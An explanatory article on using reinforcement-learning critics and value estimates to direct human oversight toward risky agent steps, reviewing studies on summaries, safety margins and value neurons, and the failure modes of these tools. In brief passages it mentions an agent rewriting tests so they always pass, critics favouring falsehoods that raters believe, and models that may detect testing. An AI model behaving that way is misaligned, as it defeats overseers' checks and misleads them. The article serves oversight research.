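# How trustworthy are learned value functions as diagnostic instruments for oversight?

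## What is a learned value function, and what would an overseer ask of it?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI agent by trial and error. The agent acts, a scoring rule returns a reward, and the training algorithm makes the actions that preceded high reward more likely. Many of these algorithms also train a second network, whose only output is a forecast of how much more reward the agent will collect before the run ends. Researchers call the forecast a learned value function and the network a critic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this arrangement to 1983, when Barto and colleagues used a two-part system of this kind to balance a pole.

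The forecast might also help an overseer, meaning whoever has to answer for the agent's conduct, choose which steps to read. An agent that works for hours on a software project takes far more steps than a person can read. If its predicted chance of success drops sharply at step 412, that step looks like a good place to start. How good a place it is depends first on what the critic predicts, and then on how accurate its predictions are.

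### Definitions, and one run in five steps

A policy, written π, is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, today usually a neural network. A state *s* is the situation the agent acts from. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text produced so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses this setup. For an agent that uses tools, it is often more convenient to treat a whole step, such as one command, as the action.

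The return from time *t* is the total reward from there to the end of the run:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that work on language models usually sets it to 1, so that nothing shrinks. Four further quantities build on the return:

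$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s] \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a]$$

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s) \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The value function V gives the expected return from a state, and Q gives the expected return from a state and a given first action. The advantage A measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in that state. The temporal-difference (TD) error δ is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value predicted before that reward. The superscript π marks the policy, since a state's value depends on which policy acts from there. For example, a half-finished proof may have a value of 0.9 if a strong model will complete it and 0.2 if a weak one will.

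The simplest reward is 1 for success at the end of the run and 0 for failure. With γ = 1, the return is also either 1 or 0, so its expected value is the probability that the agent succeeds. Suppose an agent has to fix a bug, and succeeds if its program passes a set of timed tests. The values below are invented, and each is the agent's exact probability of success.

| Step | What the agent does | V before the step | TD error | Advantage | Best minus worst action |
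|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reproduces the bug | 0.60 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.10 |
| 2 | Finds the faulty function | 0.65 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.10 |
| 3 | Deletes a configuration file that looks unused | 0.70 | −0.45 | −0.45 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Writes a patch | 0.25 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.30 |
| 5 | Submits; the tests time out | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |

At step 3 this policy leaves the file alone nine times in ten, and then succeeds with probability 0.75. One time in ten it deletes the file, which lowers its probability of success to 0.25. The value before the step is the weighted average, 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70, and the advantage of deleting is 0.25 − 0.70 = −0.45.

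At step 5, however, the TD error differs from the advantage. Without its configuration file, the program runs slowly and finishes within the time limit on three attempts in ten. Submitting is the only action left, so its advantage is zero, but the TD error is −0.30 because this attempt happened to fail. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the TD error as a single-sample approximation to the advantage, because it reflects both the quality of the action and the luck of what followed. When a language model only writes text, luck plays no part in the next state, which is the old text plus the new token. Lambert shows that in this case the TD error computed from exact values equals the advantage.

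The five TD errors add up to −0.60, which is the outcome, 0, minus the first prediction, 0.60. With γ = 1 and a critic that stays fixed during the run, the errors always add up to this difference, even if the predictions are inaccurate. An inaccurate critic divides the same shortfall among the wrong steps. For example, a critic that predicted 0.60 at every step would assign the whole shortfall to the submission.

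### How a critic learns

Nobody can give a critic the true values to copy. Engineers have only runs and their outcomes, and the plainest method is regression on those outcomes. The training algorithm adjusts the critic's parameters to shrink the squared difference between each prediction and the return that followed:

$$\text{loss} = \text{average of } \left(\hat V(s_t) - G_t\right)^2$$

In the example, all five states receive the target 0, including the one from which the agent had a 70% chance of success. Li and colleagues note that the same happens in language models with a single reward at the end, where the final outcome becomes the target at every token of the response. A target from a single run nearly always differs from the state's true value. The method works because the prediction that minimises squared error is the mean of the targets. If 700 of 1,000 runs from similar states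 succeed, the best single prediction for those states is 0.7. Exact states rarely recur in long texts, so the network has to pool similar states, and its predictions depend heavily on which states it treats as similar.

The alternative is bootstrapping, in which the critic's own next prediction replaces the part of the return that has yet to happen. The update is

$$\hat V(s_t) \leftarrow \hat V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

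with a small step size α. Take α = 0.1 and the state before step 3. Bootstrapping moves its value from 0.70 to 0.655 as soon as the agent has deleted the file. Regression on the outcome waits for the end of the run and then moves the value to 0.63, pulled down partly by the bad luck at step 5. Bootstrapping gives steadier targets for this reason. The price is that any error in the prediction for the next state passes into the prediction for this one.

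Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard critic-based algorithm for language models, uses both methods. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced it. PPO alternates between collecting runs and updating the policy. It raises the probability of actions with positive estimated advantage and lowers that of actions with negative estimated advantage, and it clips the update so that no batch of runs can move the policy far. In the usual pipeline for training on human feedback, PPO involves four models: the policy, a reward model, a frozen copy of the original policy and the critic. According to Lambert, the critic in this pipeline usually predicts the return after a deduction for the policy's drift from the frozen copy. In that case, an overseer would be wrong to read the critic's output as a pure probability of success.

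The advantages in PPO come from generalized advantage estimation, the method of *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015). It adds up the TD errors from the present step onward with shrinking weights:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

With λ = 0 only the immediate TD error counts, and with λ = 1 the sum equals the actual return minus the predicted value. The critic's regression target is this advantage estimate plus its earlier prediction, so λ also sets how much the critic learns from outcomes rather than from its own predictions. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for language models. At that setting, and with exact values, the five steps of the example receive estimates of −0.51, −0.59, −0.67, −0.24 and −0.30. The deletion still gets the lowest estimate, but the two harmless steps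 before it score almost as badly because their estimates include the later failure. This does little harm in training, since over thousands of runs the good first steps also get credit for successes. An overseer has only one run to judge, so they should recompute the one-step TD errors instead of using the advantages logged by the training code.

There is a deeper reason why a critic that serves training well may serve a reader badly. The policy update multiplies each action's score by the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely, and the critic enters as a baseline *b(s)* that the algorithm subtracts from the return. Averaged over the policy's own actions, the baseline's contribution is

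$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

Any baseline that depends only on the state therefore leaves the update correct on average, even if the baseline is very inaccurate. A good critic makes the update less noisy, which is all the algorithm needs from it when λ = 1. At lower values of λ, the critic's errors bias the update. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, count this tolerance of imperfect critics as a strength of value modelling. For oversight it is a drawback, because a well-trained policy is only weak evidence that its critic is accurate.

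### Neighbours of the critic

Several other networks also produce scores during training. One is the reward model, which takes a prompt and a finished answer and returns a single number for the whole answer. It is typically trained on pairs of answers that people have compared. The critic predicts the reward that this model gives.

An outcome reward model is closer to a value function, since at every token it outputs the probability that the final answer will be correct. When the reward is success or failure, this is almost the definition of V. According to Lambert, the difference is where the training targets come from. An outcome reward model learns from a fixed set of labelled answers, whereas a critic learns from runs of the current policy, so the critic's targets change as the policy changes.

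A process reward model scores whether each reasoning step is sound. Soundness and value can part company in both directions. A correct first step on a problem far beyond the agent's ability is sound and has a low value after it. A slip that the agent reliably notices and repairs is unsound and costs almost nothing. (The line blurs when developers label steps by continuing the run from each of them and counting successes, as some do.)

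Language models that write critiques are the most likely to be confused with critics in the sense used here, because of the name. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains such models partly by rewarding critiques that resemble those of human reviewers. These models give a verdict with reasons, while a critic in the present sense outputs a number that later outcomes can show to be wrong. One model can do both. Shan and colleagues built a critic that reasons in words about a partial solution and then rates the chance of success as an integer from 0 to 10. Their prompt also supplies the acting model's size and average success rate, and they report that GPT-5, a strong model, estimated values poorly without enough knowledge of the policy it was judging. A model that judges reasoning well therefore can't replace a critic unless it also has a good idea of what the particular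 agent will do next.

### Four questions for an overseer

An overseer could use a value function to investigate at least four questions. Each needs its own suspicion score, which is the number the overseer uses to sort steps or runs before inspecting the top of the list. Hats mark the critic's estimates.

| Question | Suspicion score | What has to be accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Level: will this run fail? | $1 - \hat V(s_t)$ | The probability itself (calibration) |
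| Order: which of these steps is worst? | $-\hat A(s_t, a_t)$ | The ranking of advantages, whatever their scale |
| Change: where did it go wrong? | $-\delta_t$ | Differences between neighbouring states of one run |
| Stakes: where would a mistake cost most? | $\max_a \hat Q(s_t,a) - \min_a \hat Q(s_t,a)$, over actions the policy might take | Values of actions the agent did not take |

The scores disagree even when the values are exact. In the bug-fixing run, the level score peaks before step 4, after the harm has occurred and just as the agent is about to act sensibly. The change score ranks the deletion first and the unlucky submission second. The order score also ranks the deletion first but assigns no blame to the submission, because it measures the quality of the choice, excluding luck. An overseer should use the change score to find out what happened and the advantage to find out what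 the agent did badly. Calculating the advantage requires either a separate estimate of Q or several samples of what follows the action.

The gap is wider with an imperfect critic, which can be accurate in one of these ways and useless in another. If a policy succeeds in 60% of its runs, a critic that outputs 0.60 in every state is perfectly calibrated, because 60% of the states it values at 0.60 lead to success, but its values contain no information about any particular step. A critic whose values are all too high by 0.2 is poorly calibrated, but the offset cancels out of every TD error except the last, so the critic locates a mistake in the middle of a run as well as an exact critic would.

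A critic that ranks states correctly can still misjudge which fall in value is larger. Suppose a critic outputs the square of each true value, which preserves the ranking of states. A fall from 0.30 to 0.10 is larger than one from 0.95 to 0.80 (0.20 versus 0.15), but in the critic's outputs the first is only 0.08 and the second is 0.26.

Unlike the other questions, the stakes question concerns the state before the agent acts. The stakes don't depend on which action the agent then chooses, whereas a TD error exists only after the agent has acted and the next state is known. If the agent had left the configuration file alone, step 3 would have shown a TD error of +0.05 and attracted no attention, although half the probability of success depended on that choice. The change score can't detect such near misses. Stakes are difficult to measure with PPO's critic because it estimates V and doesn't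 take an action as input. When the agent only writes text, the overseer can append each candidate continuation and read the value of the resulting state. When the agent operates tools, someone has to train a Q function or try the alternatives in a sandbox.

All four scores are in units of the reward that the critic learned to predict, which may not be what the overseer cares about. *What Values May an AI Learn?*, an essay from an introductory series on AI alignment, describes a toy chatbot whose critic learns from human ratings. Raters sometimes reward falsehoods they believe, so a critic that tracks agreement with the rater's beliefs will predict reward better than one that tracks honesty, and further training will favour it. Similarly, if the agent in the example had rewritten the tests so that they always pass, an accurate critic would have shown a rise. An overseer looking for such cheating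 therefore has to inspect unexplained rises as well as drops, and even a rise appears only if the critic's predictions had not already accounted for the cheating.

### Pipelines that train no critic

Many language models finish training with no critic for an overseer to examine. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the critic to save resources. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that the critic is typically as big as the policy, so the saving is large. Lambert adds that researchers had never settled on good practice for training a value function from a language model.

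GRPO has the policy answer the same prompt several times and grades each answer against the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}$$

*What Broke & Why* (2026) gives an example in which four attempts at a mathematics question score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answers an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. A similar method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), subtracts the average score of the other answers and does not divide by the standard deviation. It gives the right answers +2/3 and the wrong ones −2/3.

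The group mean is itself a value estimate of the starting state, before the model has written anything. These methods give an overseer no information about later states, because they assign the same advantage to every token of an answer, whether it belongs to the step that ruined the answer or to a step that was fine.

Researchers returned to critics in 2025 and 2026, largely because longer tasks made this uniform credit seem wasteful. Value-Calibrated PPO and its successor VAPO, both from 2025, train the critic before the policy starts to learn. Shan and colleagues followed with their reasoning critic. Li and colleagues found that ordinary critics' values varied too little within a response, so they developed a version of PPO that trains the critic on only a few widely spaced states of each response. These groups wanted to improve training, and an overseer benefits only if the developer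 has kept the critic and grants access to it.

Otherwise the overseer has to build one, and could follow the method of an experiment by Shan and colleagues. They froze a policy, the open model Qwen3-8B-Base, let it answer a separate set of mathematics problems, and trained critics of various sizes to predict the outcomes from partial answers. To grade the critics, they had the policy continue each of a set of partial answers several times and used the average result as the reference value. Freezing the policy keeps the critic's target from changing during training, but the critic goes out of date once the developer updates the model. Building a new critic also lets the overseer choose which outcome the critic predicts. That outcome could be a breach of a security rule instead of a passed test, provided that somebody can label enough runs in which such a breach occurred.

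## Have value estimates helped people find the moments that need attention?

Researchers have used value estimates to direct human attention since at least 2018, in video games, a driving simulator, hospital records and language models. In two user studies from that year, people were better at judging agents after seeing moments that the agents' Q-values marked as high-stakes than after seeing random ones. A later experiment in an Atari game used a score that was not a value estimate to pick out 5% of an agent's decisions, which contained 47% of the agent's losses. No human took part in that experiment.

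### Showing people the high-stakes moments

Most of a long recording of an agent is uneventful, and a person who watches from the start may give up before anything important happens. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) proposed an algorithm that chooses clips by the stakes score (the highest Q-value in a state minus the lowest), which the paper calls the state's importance. The algorithm runs the agent through 50 simulated games and keeps the five most important moments. Each clip lasts 40 steps, so the viewer can see what led to the decision and what resulted from it.

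Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three Pac-Man agents with average scores of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned a small bonus for picking the better one. Their odds of choosing correctly were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the games. The opening clips were misleading, probably because the strongest agent took more risks early on. The advantage over random clips was significant for only one of the three pairs of agents, but in a second experiment with 48 people it held for all three. A variant that avoids near-duplicate clips did even better on the hardest pair.

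Amir and Amir also point out two weaknesses of the importance score. It relies on the agent's own Q-values, which may be inaccurate if the agent is poorly trained, so the summary can leave out the situations a person would most want to see. It also depends on the worst available action, even if the agent would never take it. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and at almost every point some of them would ruin the answer, so a score computed over all tokens would mark nearly everything as important.

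Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, compared the best action with the average one instead. They call a state critical if

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t$$

where |𝒜| is the number of actions and *t* is a threshold. The two scores can disagree widely. Suppose an agent has ten possible actions, of which nine lead to success with probability 0.9 and one leads to certain failure. The importance score is 0.9, but the gap between best and average is only 0.09. If one action is good and nine are fatal, the scores are 0.9 and 0.81. An overseer who worries about a rare destructive action, such as deleting a configuration file, is therefore better served by the importance score, restricted to actions that the agent might plausibly take.

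In their main study, Huang and colleagues trained two policies to steer a simulated car on a motorway. The policies crashed about equally often, once every 700 and once every 640 steps, but the weaker one failed in some simple traffic situations that the other could handle. Sixty people saw both policies in either ten critical states, ten random states or a one-minute recording. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine traffic situations. Only those who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the weaker policy than from the other. Stated trust differed in the same direction, but most of those differences were not significant.

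People who had seen critical states were also less inclined to take control from either policy. This added trust is risky if the Q-values are wrong, because a danger not reflected in them never appears among the critical states. An earlier experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests that people are poor at noticing such gaps. They showed 72 people hand-made sets of critical states from the game Pong, some with a deliberate fault. Trust fell sharply when a set showed the agent making a wrong move, but stated trust didn't fall when a set left out an important situation. People tended to take control more often in that case, but the effect wasn't statistically significant.

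In both 2018 papers, people judged an agent as a whole. A good summary of an agent's general behaviour may not help them find the faulty step in a single run. Later researchers added explanations of single decisions to such summaries, for example by marking the parts of the screen that influenced the agent. The results were mixed.

### Situations with no way out

Hospital records describe decisions with real stakes, but researchers cannot replay those decisions. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) studied intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They looked for dead-ends, conditions from which a patient will die whatever treatment follows.

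They trained two Q functions on past cases, without discounting. The reward for one is −1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise. For the other it is +1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise. Both estimate what would happen under the best possible later treatment, and an asterisk marks this difference from the value of an actual policy. For the first function, *Q*\*<sub>D</sub>, the quantity −*Q*\*<sub>D</sub>(*s*,*a*) is the lowest achievable probability of death after treatment *a*, and 1 + *Q*\*<sub>D</sub>(*s*,*a*) is the highest achievable probability of survival. Fatemi and colleagues derive a safety rule from it:

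$$\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q^*_D(s,a)$$

If a treatment leaves at most a 20% chance of survival, a policy should choose it at most 20% of the time.

When an ordinary value puts an agent's chance of success at 10%, an overseer can't tell whether the situation is hopeless or the agent is just bad at getting out of it. A best-case value of 10% means that even a perfect agent would probably fail, so the decision worth inspecting lies earlier in the run. But best-case values are harder to check, since nobody has a perfect agent to run.

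According to Fatemi and colleagues, 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival, in some cases as early as 24 hours before death. Their value estimates also showed serious deterioration four to eight hours before the clinical interventions in the records. An overseer would want such warnings, but the 12% figure comes from the value functions themselves, and it can't be checked directly because the same patient can't be given a different treatment. As a partial safeguard, the researchers use the survival function to confirm the death function's results.

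Deep reinforcement learning often overestimates values, and an overestimate in either function makes a condition look safer than it is. Fatemi and colleagues note that this reduces false alarms and increases the number of missed dead-ends. A developer can compensate by moving the alarm thresholds, but needs known outcomes to judge how far to move them.

### Tying a cheap score to measured losses

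A simulator removes the obstacle that the hospital study faced. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, worked with two Atari games, Pong and the shooting game Beamrider. A program can save either game at any step and replay it from there as often as needed, so the researchers could measure the stakes directly. Their measure, true criticality, is the reward that an agent can expect to lose if it acts at random for *n* steps:

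$$c(t,n;\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'(t,n)}[R]$$

Here *R* is the return from step *t*. The altered policy π′ picks actions uniformly at random for *n* steps and then follows π again. In *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, a two-page precursor, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2023) argue for using random actions instead of the worst ones because a policy with a blind spot may also be wrong about which actions are bad.

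The researchers estimate true criticality by playing on from the saved step. They run the normal policy once, which is enough because the games are deterministic. They then run at least ten replays with random actions inserted, until the average loss is 95% likely to lie within 0.2 of the true value. Each replay stops after 459 steps because, with a discount factor of 0.99, later rewards carry only 1% of the total weight. Even so, collecting the data for two games and two agents per game took about a week on one machine, which is far too slow for live monitoring.

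For live use, they used proxies that are easier to compute. APE-X agents learn Q-values, and their proxy is the gap between the highest and lowest Q-value, the same score that HIGHLIGHTS uses. For A3C agents, which output a probability for each action, the proxy is the gap between the largest and smallest log probability. This measures how strongly the policy prefers one action to another. A3C also trains a critic, but this proxy doesn't use it.

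To relate the proxy to measured losses, Grushin and colleagues then ran 1,000 games for each agent and picked one step from each game. They recorded the proxy at that step and measured the expected loss after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions. They sampled half of the steps at random and chose the other half to cover the rare high proxy values. For each proxy value and number of random actions, they estimated a loss that 95% of cases stay below. The safety margin is the largest number of random actions for which this bound stays within a tolerance set by the user.

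As an invented example, suppose the bound at the current proxy value is 0.2 after one random action, 0.4 after two and 0.9 after four. With a tolerance of 0.5, the safety margin is two actions. While the agent plays, the program only has to compute the proxy and look up the margin in a table.

When the researchers fitted the bounds on 800 of the games and tested them on the other 200, the measured loss stayed below the 95% bound in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the game, the agent and the number of random actions. The most useful lesson for an overseer is that the table turns a Q-value gap into a 95% bound on the reward at risk. A gap of 0.3 has no obvious meaning by itself, and its relation to the true stakes may be noisy, but noise in the proxy makes the margins more cautious.

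However, the table can't improve the ranking. By construction, the margin never rises as the proxy rises, so sorting steps by safety margin gives the same order as sorting them by proxy, apart from ties. If the proxy ranks a dangerous moment near the bottom, the safety margin does too. This happened with the A3C agent in Pong, whose proxy understated the stakes over part of its range, although the agent won almost every point.

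Grushin and colleagues tested whether low margins coincide with trouble by looking at the last steps before the agent's ship was destroyed in 100 games of Beamrider. The table gives the average margins.

| Agent and proxy | Tolerance | All steps | Four steps before | Two steps before | One step before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE-X, Q-value gap | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| APE-X, Q-value gap | 1.0 | 4.72 | 4.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
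| A3C, log-probability gap | 0.5 | 3.09 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| A3C, log-probability gap | 1.0 | 9.20 | 3.42 | 4.00 | 2.48 |

Four steps before the loss, the A3C agent's margin is already far below its average. The margin for APE-X, the only agent here with a value-based score, is still about average at that point and falls only in the last two steps. Two steps of an Atari game last a fraction of a second, so a person watching live could not react to the drop, though it could help someone reviewing the game afterwards.

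The 47% figure comes from the same experiment, but it is for the A3C agent, whose proxy used action probabilities. In 47% of cases, that proxy was among the highest 5% of all its values just before the ship was destroyed. For APE-X, whose proxy was the Q-value gap, the share was 22%, which is the relevant figure for value estimates. That is still more than four times the 5% expected from choosing steps at random. The comparison doesn't show that action probabilities are generally better at identifying these moments, because the two agents also differed in how they learned and played.

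Both percentages measure how many losses the flagged steps contain. They don't measure how many flagged steps are worth reading. Games often last thousands of steps, and in a game of 4,000, the top 5% is 200 steps, only one of which comes immediately before the ship is destroyed. A reviewer can skip through neighbouring steps quickly in a game, but 200 separate commands in a software project would take much longer to review. Grushin and colleagues suggest that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent roughly half of the agent's errors. That would also require a supervisor who knows a better action and has time to take it, and they leave a user study to future work.

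True criticality can also miss important moments, because it measures how much the expected outcome worsens when the agent departs from its policy. If the policy is about to make a mistake, departing from it does no harm and may help. Suppose a version of the bug-fixing agent is certain to delete the configuration file, which leaves it a 25% chance of success. Choosing at random between deleting the file and leaving it alone would give a 50% chance, so the step's criticality is −0.25, and what may be the worst decision of the run gets the lowest possible priority. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that the proxy will usually be high anyway, because the network has learned from similar situations in which the right choice mattered. Their results before the ship's destruction fit this explanation, but it means that the proxy is most useful where it differs from true criticality,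 the measure used to calibrate it.

Moving the method from Atari to a language-model agent would take some work. A developer can save and restore a coding agent's sandbox, but can't undo an email the agent has sent. Random actions are also a problem, because a random token is usually gibberish and a random command usually produces an error, and neither resembles a mistake the agent would make. An overseer could insert a weaker model's actions instead, but the margins would then reflect the weaker model's mistakes.

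A follow-up paper, *Combining AI control systems and human decision support via robustness and criticality* (Woods, Grushin and colleagues, 2024), applied safety margins to an agent that plans ahead with a learned model of the game. This time the proxy was value-based: the reward expected under the policy minus the reward expected after one worst-case step. When an obstacle was approaching in Beamrider, the proxy was 23.4, and a user had to accept a possible loss of 220 points to get a margin of four random actions. In a quiet moment the proxy was 2.95, and accepting a possible loss of 101 points gave the same margin. The proxy was about eight times as high in the first case but the loss was only about twice as large, which illustrates why the raw score is hard to interpret. Woods and colleagues present these as case studies and also leave human trials to later work.

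### Values inside a language model

Some recent work looks for value estimates in language models' own activations. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, reported signs of TD learning inside Llama 3 70B. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, asked whether a few neurons hold most of the information about a model's chance of answering correctly. They use "neuron" to mean one position in the list of numbers that a layer outputs at each token.

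Xu and colleagues trained a probe, a small two-layer network that reads the activations of one layer and outputs a value. They trained it to minimize the squared TD errors along each answer, with a final reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They then removed the inputs with the smallest weights. The probe predicted success about as well with 1% of its inputs as with all of them. They call the remaining inputs value neurons, by analogy with brain cells that respond to the value of a stimulus. The test shows that a small set of neurons is enough to predict success, although other neurons may hold the same information.

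This test uses the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance gives 0.5. Before the model had written a word, the probe averaged 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions. Asking the models to state their confidence gave 0.52, but question length alone gave 0.62, and for the smallest model question length beat the probe on both sets. At the end of an answer, the probe's AUC was mostly above 0.8, but on a different set of mathematics problems, so comparing the two results can't show how much the probe improves over the course of an answer. The AUC also compares whole answers, often to different questions, so a probe can score well by recognising hard questions.

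A second probe comes closer to locating mistakes. Xu and colleagues split answers into paragraphs and had the model continue several times from the end of each one to get a reference value at that point. They trained the probe to predict the change in value across each paragraph, and called its most important inputs dopamine neurons, after the brain cells that signal unexpected reward. In their examples, one such neuron's activation rises when the model finds a key step and drops at a logical error.

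The overall numbers are more modest. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes in the chance of success averaged 0.28 across layers, where 1 would be a perfect ranking and 0 no relation. That figure covers only paragraphs in which the chance of success changed by more than 0.3. With a cutoff of 0.1, the correlation was 0.15. An overseer can't apply this filter in advance, because the value estimates are supposed to identify the paragraphs with sharp changes.

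The most dramatic result comes from a knock-out experiment in which Xu and colleagues set 1% of the neurons in a single layer to zero and tested the damaged model on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They repeated this for four layers and with several ways of choosing the neurons.

| Neurons set to zero | Average accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Random | 74.6% |
| Most useful for predicting the next token | 76.4% |
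| Largest weights | 71.6% |
| Chosen by Wanda, an existing pruning method | 65.8% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |

Accuracy without the value neurons ranged from 1.2% to 37%, depending on the layer. In a further test on one layer, removing them also hurt performance on two other reasoning benchmarks but had little effect on factual recall.

The experiment shows that the model needs these neurons to solve mathematics problems, but not that the model uses a forecast of its own success. Damage that disrupts long chains of text would also hurt reasoning more than short factual answers. Xu and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary and name two possible confounds. Probes trained on different answers may select different neurons, and the selected neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. In one layer, they found that removing the value neurons did more damage than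 removing any of several known groups of unusual neurons and weights. They thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication but do not report its results.

For oversight, a probe trained by TD learning to predict reward in one sense adds little to a critic, because it is itself a small critic that reuses most of the policy's computation. It has the same training signal and can inherit the same errors.

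A probe on a model's activations takes very little compute to train and run, and it works on models whose developers trained no critic. Xu and colleagues found substantial overlap between the value neurons of a base model and those of two versions later trained with reinforcement learning. The activations may also contain information that an outside judge lacks about what this particular model can do. But the overseer needs access to those activations, and Xu and colleagues warn that a probe may need retraining when the policy changes substantially.

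Researchers have proposed several uses for value estimates in monitoring. One idea to investigate is whether falling values can warn of errors while a model is still reasoning. Another is that a mismatch between internal values and visible behaviour might reveal that a model suspects it is being tested, a hypothesis they say needs direct evaluation. Their experiments used single answers to set questions, whereas an agent may take hundreds of steps with tools. A direct test for oversight would give two groups of reviewers logs of a language-model agent with known mistakes. One group would see the steps sorted by a value-based score, and the other would see them sorted by something trivial, such as length. The test would compare how many mistakes each group finds in an hour.

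## Why do learned values come out wrong, and by how much?

Every use of value estimates described so far depends on the estimates being roughly right. When researchers compared critics' estimates with the returns that followed, the average errors ranged from under 1% to more than 900% of the true value, depending on the task and the training method. The largest errors come from algorithms that learn from the highest of several uncertain estimates, which makes values too high. The critics that PPO trains for language models don't take a maximum, but they have other errors. In a 2026 experiment on competition mathematics, a standard critic's estimates were too high for answers likely to fail and too low for answers likely to succeed.

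### Why the highest of several estimates is too high

Q-learning is an old and widely used method for learning the value of each action in each state. After an action leads to a reward *r* and a new state *s′*, the algorithm moves its estimate toward the target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s', a')$$

The maximum reflects the assumption that the agent will take the best action available in *s′*. The Q functions in the hospital study and in the APE-X game agents belong to this family.

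Suppose every estimate is right on average, so that each equals the true value plus an error ε with mean zero. The highest estimate is always at least as high as the estimate for the action that is really best, and that estimate averages out to its true value. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \big(Q(s,a) + \varepsilon_a\big)\right] \;\ge\; \max_a Q(s,a)$$

Even if no single estimate is biased, the highest estimate exceeds the best action's true value on average whenever errors can push another action's estimate above the best action's.

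Suppose ten actions are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent error drawn from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The highest estimate is negative only if all ten are, which happens about one time in a thousand. On average it is 1.54, so Q-learning would value the state at 1.54 on average, although its true value is 0. The average is 0.56 with two actions and 2.51 with a hundred. This effect requires errors that differ between actions. If all ten estimates are too high by the same amount, taking the maximum adds no further error.

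Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this bias as a major reason why Q-learning failed when researchers combined it with neural networks. They worked out its size for *n* equally good actions whose errors are spread evenly between −ε and +ε:

$$\text{average overestimation} = \gamma\,\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

With five actions, errors of up to 0.1 and γ close to 1, a single update overestimates by at most about 0.067. The bias disappears if the best action is so far ahead that no error can change which action ranks first. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected more trouble in navigation, where many movements are about equally good, than in board games, where few moves are. A coding agent that can search the same files with a dozen equivalent commands is more like the navigation case.

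Bootstrapping then passes the bias backwards from state to state. Suppose the maximum adds an average bias *b* in every state. A state's value inherits γ*b* from the maximum taken one step later, γ²*b* from the one after that, and so on:

$$\gamma b + \gamma^2 b + \gamma^3 b + \dots = \frac{\gamma b}{1-\gamma}$$

At γ = 0.99 the total is 99 times *b*. With γ = 1 the sum has no limit, but in a run that ends, the error is roughly *b* times the number of steps remaining. A bias of 0.005 per step would add 0.5 to the predicted chance of success 100 steps before the end. The predictions would also drift downwards as the end approached, even if nothing went wrong. The formula assumes that the same bias recurs everywhere and that training never averages it away, so it describes a bad case rather than a typical one.

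Learned values can be far too high. Thrun and Schwartz trained a simulated robot to reach a goal worth +1 while avoiding collisions worth −1, so no return could exceed 1. With one type of network, whose linear output had no upper limit, the learned values were often 10 or more above their targets. Many critics for success-or-failure tasks could avoid such values by restricting the output to the range from 0 to 1, but the bias would remain and push values toward 1, where they look like justified confidence.

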